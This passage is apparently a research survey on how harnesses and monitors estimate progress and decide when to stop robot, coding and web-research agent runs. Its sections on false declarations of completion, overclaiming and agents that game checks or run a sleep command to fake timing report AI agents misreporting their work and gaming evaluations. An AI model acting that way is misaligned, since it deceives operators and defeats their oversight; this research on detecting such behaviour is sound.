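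These difficulties are smaller for queries that read every input table exactly once, because the table sizes limit the total work. An agent that has to convert 400 files to a new format has a roughly similar limit, but an agent looking for a bug does not, because any file it opens may reveal far more work. The mobile app adds unexpected work for the login agent, much as the customer with 9,000 orders does for a query.

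### Estimating a robot's progress from video

Unlike a query, a robot can undo its own work, for example by dropping what it is carrying. A count of completed movements would miss this, so researchers train models to estimate progress from camera images. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses videos of successful attempts and labels each frame with its position in the video, so frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% done. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) estimates the remaining work instead, by training a model to predict the number of steps left until success.

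A model trained on time-based labels can learn little more than how much time has passed. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) tested progress predictors on realistic videos and found that none did better than simply counting frames. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) reports a similar weakness in general-purpose models, which tend to output steadily rising percentages when they receive a video's frames in order, whether or not the attempt is going well. Shuffling the frames forces the model to judge each image by its content.

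Failed attempts pose another problem, because nobody knows the right percentage for a robot that has just dropped a cup. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead have annotators mark where progress stalls, reverses or recovers. They then train the model to give a lower estimate after the drop than before it or after the recovery. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues create artificial setbacks by playing parts of successful videos backwards, and also train their model to pick the better of two attempts.

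Setbacks also make progress estimates harder to score. A common score checks whether the estimates rise in the order of the frames. Wang, Niu and colleagues (*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, 2026) point out that this penalises a model for correctly lowering its estimate after a mistake. They compare estimates with a target that falls during marked mistakes and rises again during recovery. On a task with medicine bottles, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, their model was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. An earlier model trained on the same targets was off by 3.5 and ranked the moments within each recording slightly better. However, the size of each fall in the target is set by convention, and every recording ends in success, so these scores don't show whether either model can recognise a run that cannot succeed.

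Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested that more directly. Using only successful runs, they fitted a linear formula that estimates the share of a run remaining from the internal activity of a robot's control model. Their monitor compares this estimate with the share that would remain at the same step in a successful run of average length. If successful runs average 100 steps, 40% should remain at step 60. If the formula gives 70%, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap is large enough.

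On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the monitor's AUC was 0.909, but it detected failures slowly. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through, 19% by the halfway point, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. No monitor could catch every failure early, because some happen late, but stopping a run that is nearly over saves little.

Some of the late detections may also be due to elapsed time alone. Once a run lasts longer than the average successful one, the expected remaining share drops below zero, and the gap between it and the formula's output keeps widening even if that output stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't include a plain time limit among the monitors they compared, so it is unclear how many of these failures a timer would have caught.

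On a real robot arm, the AUC for separating good moments from bad ones was 0.78 overall but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than chance. When that task was excluded from the training data, its AUC was 0.84. With only 20 test runs per task, these per-task figures are probably unreliable.

Estimates can also fall well after a robot starts failing. In one *Motus2* (2026) example, a robot must put a phone in a box and close the lid. The estimate peaks at 0.60 with the phone inside and drops to −0.26 only after the robot has failed to close the lid several times. In some *PF-RL* (2026) runs, the estimate flattens or falls during a failed grasp and rises again when the robot recovers, so a rule that stopped at the first plateau would have ended runs that were about to improve. A slow robot can also look like a failing one, so the vision-language model used as a monitor in *Deployment-Time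 Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) receives the elapsed time and the time limit along with the video.

Most progress models are built to provide rewards for training robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a useful reward need not be a calibrated estimate of progress. Across 40 simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues' rewards raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding task completion alone. An estimate used as a reward mainly has to move in the right direction from one moment to the next, but one used to trigger an interruption at a fixed threshold has to be calibrated.

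Agents were acting on progress estimates well before language-model agents became common. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, built an agent that follows written directions and estimates how far along them it is. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Regretful Agent*, then used a drop in that estimate to prompt the agent to return to its previous location, where it could see which directions it had already tried. Together these changes raised success by five percentage points over comparable earlier methods. Backtracking is easy for an agent that only moves around, because it has no other changes to undo.

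### What a harness can count in software work

Software agents offer more to count than robots do, because their work consists of files, tool calls and test results. Each measure has its own blind spots:

| Measure | Can it fall? | Does it stay flat before a breakthrough? | Can the agent raise it without doing the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests passed | Yes, if an edit breaks something | Often, since one missing piece can hold back many tests | Yes, by changing the tests or writing code that only satisfies them |
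| Checklist items covered | Not if the harness only ticks items off | Less often, if the items are small and separate | Yes, by touching each item superficially |
| Subgoals reached | Only if the harness rechecks earlier ones | Yes, during a long subgoal | Yes, by completing steps that don't serve the goal |
| Similarity of successive drafts | Yes, if the agent changes course | It can be high just before one | Yes, by repeating itself |

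Tests are the most direct measure, but the tests that decide the outcome may not be available during the run. Benchmarks usually hide them from the agent, and in ordinary work they may not exist yet. They can still be used to label recorded runs afterwards. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues train their monitor on runs labelled with test progress.

A full set of passing tests covers only what somebody thought to test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent had reached several subgoals without updating the pull request.

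Agents also exploit the checks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) classed 14 of 97 runs by the model Sonnet as gamed. A trigger that lets a run continue because its score is rising would not interrupt such runs.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how much of a checklist agents covered. They asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code, and used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the model received at least one line unique to it. Although every collection fitted within the models' context windows, the agents covered all the files in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs.

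A harness could compute the same count while the agent works. The count would reliably reveal files the agent had skipped, but it couldn't establish that a review was thorough, because a single search that returns one line from each file would bring it to 100%.

### When successive drafts stop changing

Some tasks have neither tests nor a checklist. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studied loops in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises it and the first revises. Such loops usually run for a fixed number of rounds, but Shrivastava's rule ends the loop when the drafts stop changing in meaning.

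After each round, a small program converts the draft into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two successive drafts is

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their embeddings

which is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. The loop ends when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. This *patience window* of two rounds prevents one small revision from ending the loop by chance.

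The full rule adds a quality check, in which a language model scores every draft and the loop ends if the score has not risen. The loop also ends if the critic approves the draft or after six rounds. Shrivastava describes the rule as waiting until the answer has stopped both changing and improving, but in the published code any one of these conditions ends the loop.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007, so the loop ended after four drafts. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162, and its quality score had risen from 0.54 to 0.64, then fallen to 0.62.

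On 60 test questions, the distance rule without the quality check stopped after 3.9 rounds on average. It used 38% fewer tokens than the six-round loop, with no detectable loss of quality. The full rule stopped after 2.4 rounds but used 129% more tokens than the six-round loop, because scoring every draft used more tokens than the skipped rounds would have.

Fixed stopping rules did better than either the distance or the quality check. Always stopping after three drafts saved 53% of the tokens at about the same quality. Returning the first draft saved 86% and gave the highest average score of any practical rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best draft for each question scored 0.115 higher on average than the sixth, but neither the distance nor the quality check could identify it. These were short factual questions that a single draft can often answer, and longer writing tasks might benefit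 more from revision.

A small distance means the writer has stopped changing its answer, either because the answer is finished or because the writer is stuck. The difference hardly matters for a rule meant only to save tokens, since both are reasons to stop. It matters more for a coding agent, whose patch also stays the same while the agent is reading.

### False declarations of completion

The simplest completion signal is the agent's statement that it has finished, and most harnesses end the run when they receive it. Several recent studies have compared these statements with an independent check.

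In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined customer-service agents that told customers about refunds or bookings missing from the database, and coding agents that operate everyday apps. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. Smyth and colleagues checked whether agents that had skipped files claimed to have read every file.

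| Task | Failed or incomplete runs in which the agent claimed completion |
|---|---|
| Airline and retail customer service (Advani) | 45–48% |
| Telecom customer service (Advani) | 3% |
| Everyday apps, with older models (Advani) | 75.8% of failures with an explicit status report |
| Robot control, Codex (RUIBench) | 70.9% |
| Robot control, Claude Code (RUIBench) | 82.1% |
| File review (Smyth and colleagues) | 52.8% |

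The file-review figure counts only explicit false claims. In another 27.5% of incomplete reviews, the agent didn't mention that it had left files unopened, so 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check whether the fix worked, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the domains works this way.

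The base-rate effect also applies to agents' claims of success. Advani counted 8,146 successful runs and 616 clear false claims of success in the customer-service data. If the agents claimed success in every successful run, about 93% of their claims were true. Under the same assumption, an agent that fails half its tasks and claims success in 80% of those failures makes true claims only 56% of the time.

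Asking another model to read the transcript is of limited help. Advani tried five language models as judges with several sets of instructions, and none got an AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in customer service. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but fell below 0.7 when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks. Giving the reviewer its own role in a team doesn't guarantee a better check either. In *TeamBench* (2026), verifier agents accepted 49.4% of the work that an automatic grader failed and rejected only 6.6% of the work that it passed.

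Inspecting the result seems more promising. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images, but they made most of their false claims without looking again. Telling the agent about each failed action reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%, because an agent can carry out every action correctly and still fail the task. A harness could therefore inspect the final result when the agent declares the task complete, and end the run only if the result passes.

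## Agents' own forecasts of cost and success

An estimate must arrive before a run ends to save tokens on that run, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the agent, which has already read the relevant files, error messages and search results. Researchers have asked agents what a task will cost, how much more budget they need and how likely they are to succeed. Agents usually underestimate how many tokens they will use and overestimate how likely they are to succeed. Their success forecasts halfway through a run are often little better than chance at separating successes from failures.

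### Forecasting cost before work begins

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents could explore the code and run existing tests before answering, but could not attempt a fix. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the best forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models underestimated their use. The error was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when the true figures ran into the millions.

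Some forecasting error is unavoidable because token use varies so much between attempts at the same task. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer more than an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. Removing the worked example of a forecast from the prompt lowered Sonnet 4.5's correlations to below 0.14 and made its underestimates larger. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) instead uses a cheap probe to predict the cost of a new coding task.

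Forecasts of time can instead be too high. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer models how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were too high, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), agents' estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, whether or not the agent succeeded.

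A consistent bias is easy to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's runtime forecasts averaged about three times the true runtime on both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias. Claude Fable 5.1's forecasts were only 1.3 times too high on average but were still typically off by a factor of 2.6. Most of that error is scatter, which a fixed correction can't remove.

Assigning a duration doesn't solve the problem either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command.

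### Asking again at every step

A forecast made at the start can't include what the agent discovers later. In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve during a run. They recorded complete runs, then gave the same model each prefix of a run, along with the budget and the amount used so far. The model had to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need to finish, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish successfully within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, answering them used none of the run's tokens and could not change the agent's behaviour.

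They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, a set of questions that require looking up several facts, with a budget of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns per run
- Warehouse, a business simulation in which the agent orders stock and manages cash, and forecasts money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens

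Each model completed 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it completed 64.

For runs that succeed, a range that contains the actual remaining cost scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) ÷ actual remaining cost

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a run needs 1,000 more tokens. A range of 800 to 1,200 scores 1 − 400 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 also contains the answer but scores zero because it is too wide. A range of 1,050 to 1,100 misses the answer and scores zero, as does "impossible". When only 400 tokens remain, a range 400 tokens wide scores zero as well, so a model has to narrow its ranges as the run goes on.

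Most of the forecast ranges missed the actual value. The highest hit rate in any environment was 50%, for Gemini in Warehouse, and on SWE-bench the rates ran from 6.5% for Qwen3 to 44% for GPT-5.2. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, more forecasts were too low than too high.

Success at a task was only weakly related to accuracy in forecasting its cost. On Search-R1, Opus had the highest success rate, at 76%, but only 23% of its forecast ranges contained the true cost, compared with 37% of Sonnet's. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a simple extrapolation, which assumes that resource use will continue at its average rate so far and which a harness can calculate with very little computation. The models usually forecast storage space more accurately than the extrapolation did, but the extrapolation was often about as accurate for money.

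The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that would fail, they still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of the run did not reliably improve their feasibility judgments. Gemini's judgments on Sokoban were better over the whole run than at the first step, but Qwen3's on SWE-bench were worse.

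### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a harness halted each run at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used by failing runs. They put the cost at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of success rate. The results varied widely between environments:

| Environment | Failing runs' tokens saved, by model | Wrong "impossible" answers, as reported |
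|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Search-R1 runs are so short that most end before the model recognises failure. Warehouse accounts for nearly all the false alarms, including 176 of GPT-5.2's 183. It is also the most artificial environment. It has no natural definition of success, so Lin and colleagues set cash targets and budgets that made half the runs infeasible.

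The reported error rates probably understate how many good runs a harness would stop. They are measured per prefix, while a run's risk of being wrongly stopped grows with repeated checks. The Warehouse rates also appear to be shares of all 1,280 prefixes, including those from infeasible runs. GPT-5.2's 176 wrong answers are 14% of that total but more than a quarter of the 640 or so feasible prefixes.

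On SWE-bench, none of the five models wrongly answered "impossible", which is more encouraging for coding agents. But Lin and colleagues checked only 512 of up to 3,715 prefixes per model, so a harness that queried the model after every step might still get false alarms.

### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast budgets on an easier version of Sokoban. They first used *supervised fine-tuning*, training the model on prompts paired with correct answers. On a test set with equal numbers of feasible and infeasible positions, its accuracy at telling them apart rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn the answer format. The original score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a formatting problem, but the 794 training examples may also have taught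 the model something about Sokoban.

Precise ranges were harder to learn. Before training, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the true number of tokens remaining. The best combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised this to 47%, and the midpoint of the range was typically 28% away from the true figure. Training on much wider ranges raised the share to about 90% or more, but those ranges extended 1,000 tokens either side of the answer in a task with a total budget of 2,500.

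Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning failed. In two versions of the experiment, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, because doing so earned an average reward of 0.1, while the untrained model was so poor at producing ranges that it averaged only 0.02. The reward was weighted to discourage this behaviour, with 0.2 for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a correct range. In a third version, the model learned to give single numbers instead of ranges.

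The improvements were also specific to each task. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when Lin and colleagues tested them in another. After training directly on SWE-bench, the same small model had 29% accuracy on feasibility and produced no scorable ranges.

### Confidence during a run

An operator without a fixed budget may care more about whether a run will succeed than about what it will cost. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success at each stage of a run. They tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, require persistent web searching, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many fields. Each model attempted every question eight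 times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each call.

Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, confidence had an AUC of 0.60 halfway through a run, 0.70 at the 90% point and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens did worse at every stage. Combining five measures did not improve on confidence alone, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUC only to 0.62. Li and colleagues did not test monitors that read a model's internal activations.

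One possible objection is that the main prompt was about the chance that the next step would find useful information, and a failing run can still include a good search. But two other prompts, about the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, produced the same pattern with one of the models on two of the benchmarks.

The weak halfway signal would make a poor trigger. The table shows the effect of flagging every run whose confidence is below a threshold. The share of successful runs flagged is approximate, calculated from the average precision, recall and failure rate that Li and colleagues report.

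| Moment and threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80 | 62% | About 48% | 68% |
| Halfway, below 90 | 96% | About 88% | 64% |
| At the end, below 80 | 46% | About 4% | 95% |
| At the end, below 90 | 76% | About 17% | 88% |

About 62% of the runs failed, so a run stopped at random would have failed anyway almost as often as one stopped by either halfway threshold. In practice, a run's halfway point is also unknown while the run is in progress.

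### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the early signal's weakness to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. Its confidence in the abandoned line then has little bearing on the outcome.

One BrowseComp question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70 to 65. Its confidence was 60 when it switched to schools attended by Nobel laureates, and 55 when it combined the two clues. The combined search led to the right person, and confidence rose to 95 as the agent confirmed the answer. A trigger that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60 would have ended this run at the combined search.

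Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found but almost never flagged a switch that wasn't there. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam.

Question difficulty could explain both the frequent switching and the weak signal, so Li and colleagues grouped BrowseComp questions by how often one model, GLM-4.7, answered them correctly. In every group, confidence was close to useless just before the last switch and much better five steps later. AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for hard questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 for easy ones.

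This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the point five steps after the last switch is also closer to the end of the run, when confidence becomes more informative anyway. A harness also can't wait for the last switch, because it can't determine whether another will follow.

If path switching weakens the signal, confidence should be more informative in tasks where changing direction is harder. Li and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which agents create and modify files, so earlier actions constrain later ones. Agents switched paths less often there, in half the runs. The AUC for confidence at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

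Other results for coding agents are less encouraging. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, recorded runs by three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. They then asked a separate copy of the same model to estimate the chance of success at several points:

| Tasks | AUC halfway | AUC at the end |
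|---|---|---|
| Web research and expert questions (Li and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 0.66–0.78 | 0.79–0.87 |
| SWE-bench Pro (Kaddour and colleagues) | 0.51–0.64 | 0.51–0.58 |

Finishing a run improved the agents' estimates of success much less on SWE-bench Pro than on the research questions. One plausible reason is that an agent can check its answer to a research question against every clue, but it can't see the tests that decide whether a patch passes. The copies that Kaddour and colleagues used could read the code but not run it, which would have made checking even harder. Their figures are also imprecise because there were few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimate runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

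Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All ten were overconfident. Only four models' estimates separated successes from failures, as measured by AUC, significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on runs that would succeed, which at first improved their AUC. Later they slowly raised their estimates on failing runs too, and their AUC fell below its starting point.

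Forecasts that drop over time aren't necessarily more informative. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on successful runs as on failing ones. Stopping runs whenever the estimate fell below a fixed threshold of 30% would therefore have ended many of them late, largely regardless of whether they were going to succeed.

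So some coding runs don't give the stronger signal expected from path switching. Terminal-Bench may be unusual, or its higher AUC may come partly from models recognising hard tasks.

### Reflecting midway or retrying at the end

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on an agent's confidence. One, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), intervenes during the run when confidence falls below a threshold (80 in this comparison). The harness then shows the agent its own reasons for doubt and prompts it for a new response.

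The other method, from *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent finish and starts again if confidence in the final answer is too low. *BrowseConf* tested a version with a threshold of 90 and up to ten attempts, in which the harness gave the agent answers to avoid on each new attempt. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the method returns the answer with the highest confidence.

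Retrying after completion gave more accurate answers than reflecting midway for a similar total number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Accuracy also kept rising with the number of permitted attempts.

However, one method intervenes during the run and keeps its history, while the other waits until the end and starts afresh. The advantage could therefore come from better timing, the fresh start or both. Li and colleagues did not test a fresh start midway through a run, so their result does not rule out early restarts.

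Retrying also uses more tokens than a single attempt, because every failing run continues to the end. It saves tokens only when it takes fewer attempts than a method that always makes a fixed number. In the original experiments by Ou and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b answered 33.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts raised this to 47.5%. Retrying only when confidence was low reached 54.5% with an average of 3.9 attempts.

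### When a poorly calibrated forecast is still useful

Ou and colleagues' retries worked even though the models were badly overconfident. Answers with a confidence of 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time. But answers with confidence below 70 were almost never right, so low confidence was a good reason to try again. Ou and colleagues chose the confidence threshold by checking how accurate answers above each score were on a separate set of questions, so the scores didn't have to be true probabilities.

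A well-placed threshold can improve decisions even if the ranking stays the same. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose even though it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve.

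Recalibration can't fix a forecast that ranks runs poorly. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates into realistic probabilities. This cut the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1, but the AUC stayed at 0.58 because the conversion doesn't change the order of the runs. When forecasts rank runs this poorly, the corrected values mostly stay close to the overall success rate, 35% in this case, so they give an operator little reason to treat one run differently from another.

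Changing the prompt may improve how well the estimates rank good patches above bad ones. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, though neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex just gave lower estimates for good and bad patches alike.

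The threshold also has to suit the stage of the run, since average confidence can rise or fall as a run continues. One way to do this is to train a separate classifier for each step number, as Sadhuka and colleagues do. Any threshold can still fail if training rewards the agent for inflating its reports.

In web research, an agent's confidence in its finished answer is good enough to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. For interrupting a run midway, the best-supported signal from the agent itself is an explicit answer of "impossible" on a coding task, and the evidence for it comes from replays of 64 runs per model. Halting on a false "impossible" would end a good run, so a harness could run another check first.

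## Separate monitors tested on recorded runs

An agent's forecast of its own progress comes from the same model that may have misunderstood the task. A separate monitor can learn from thousands of finished runs, and it can be small enough to check a run every few steps. Researchers mostly test such monitors by *replay*: they find the step where the monitor would have stopped each recorded run, then add up what stopping there would have saved and lost.

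### Token probabilities and internal activations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and some software reports these probabilities without extra computation. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to save energy when an agent runs locally on a laptop. For each step, its monitor records the probabilities of the ten least likely tokens the agent wrote, the length of the output, and the overlap with the previous step, which is high when the agent repeats itself. A set of decision trees, trained on whether past runs succeeded, then decides once, at a step fixed in advance, whether to stop the run.

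With a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor's AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7. Using it at step 5 to decide whether to stop each run would have cut wasted energy by 18–19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. Wasted energy includes the energy already spent on successful runs that the monitor would have stopped. The estimate of lost successes is rough because the agent solved only 94 of 500 tasks, and 5% of 94 is fewer than five. No run succeeded after step 60, and Pham and colleagues excluded later steps from their calculation to avoid counting savings that a plain step limit could achieve. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on web questions, the monitor did no better than guessing.

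In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to choosing a token. A linear formula, or *probe*, turns the activations at the end of each action into a failure score. In each of the first six rounds, a gate stops the run if the score is too high. They tested this with three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game with runs of at most 20 rounds, and WebShop, a simulated online store with runs of at most 10.

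A successful run has to pass every gate. If two gates each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through 98% if they stop the same runs but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched 46,656 combinations of gate settings for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of all successes. With that share set at 90%, the combined gates saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment, compared with 3% to 40% for the best single gate.

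They also ran the same procedure with a scorer that used only token probabilities, output length and error messages, much like the inputs Pham and colleagues used. This scorer consistently saved fewer tokens than the probe. In the most extreme case, when 95% of successful runs had to be kept, it saved 10% of tokens and the probe saved 42%. Adding these inputs to the probe did not improve it. Activations therefore seem to hold information about the outcome that simple behavioural measures do not capture, at least in short runs by small models. But operators can read activations only in models they host themselves, which rules out most commercial models.

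### Behaviour, other attempts and past fixes

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to make benchmarks cheaper to run, since a single pass can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The monitor uses 115 measures of behaviour, such as the number of file reads per edit and the steps since the last test, as well as the text of the run and its overlap with the reference solution, if there is one. It is trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. After every step, one set of decision trees estimates the chance of success and another estimates the chance of failure. When either estimate passes a threshold, the run stops and the benchmark records the prediction as the result.

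On SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 0.95, the monitor stopped 35% of runs, predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Using only the failure predictor would have stopped 14% of runs, nearly 97% of them correctly, and saved 15% of steps. The reference solution made little difference, which is encouraging because ordinary work has none. But the monitor was trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Shi and colleagues intend it for benchmarks rather than live work. On Terminal-Bench, with a threshold of 0.90, it saved 25% of steps when the agent's model was missing from the training data, but only 7% when the harness was missing.

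*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents Precog-RM, which needs labelled attempts at the task it is monitoring. The monitor converts each action and result into an embedding, and a small network condenses the sequence into a single point. The prediction depends on whether that point is closer to the average successful attempt or the average failed one. For complete runs, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across three benchmarks and three models.

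Unfinished runs were harder to predict. A version trained on prefixes, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, stopped 45% of customer-service runs, predicted 84% of those correctly and saved 20% of steps. It saved 16% of steps on function-calling tasks, and its predictions on medical diagnosis were close to chance. A version trained on some benchmarks did no better than an untrained network on a new one.

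Reinforcement learning produces many labelled attempts at each task because the model tries it repeatedly, whereas a developer with a new bug has no labelled attempts at fixing it. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop runs during this kind of training, with each stopped run's predicted outcome as its reward. One configuration cut training compute by 47.3%, and the resulting model solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before training. A looser threshold cut compute by 63% but lowered the score to 28.3%, because every wrong prediction also gives the model a wrong reward.

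In *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the harness keeps short summaries of successful fixes to earlier bugs and shows the agent the most similar one. After each edit or test, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its patch is sufficient, and it stops if the rating exceeds 90. Agents that write several candidate patches and choose among them stop writing new ones when a finished candidate scores above 90 or below 40. The agent's own model gives the ratings, so EET is not really a separate monitor. Guo and colleagues had to run it live because the retrieved fix changes what the agent does.

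Across six combinations of agent and model, EET lowered the total cost by 19% to 55%. The share of tasks solved never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, and for one agent it rose by more than seven. A fixed limit on tool calls, which Guo and colleagues tested on two of the three agents, lowered the cost by 41% on average but also reduced the share of tasks solved by 10.7 points.

For one of the six combinations, they also tested retrieval and stopping separately. Retrieval alone raised the agent's cost by 3%, while the two together lowered it by 28%. Stopping alone lowered the cost by 59%, but the share of tasks solved fell by 10.4 percentage points, so the agent's confidence was a poor guide to when to stop without a past fix for comparison.

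Guo and colleagues report early stops on about 11% of tasks, which doesn't fit their other figures. One agent normally writes four candidates per task, and with EET its average on unsolved tasks fell to 2.7. A drop that large requires early stops on at least 43% of the unsolved tasks. The 11% figure probably leaves out some kinds of stop.

The table also includes StopLoss, Liang and colleagues' monitor. The table's last column mixes energy, tokens, steps and dollars, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

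| Source | What the monitor reads | What it learns from | When it decides | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
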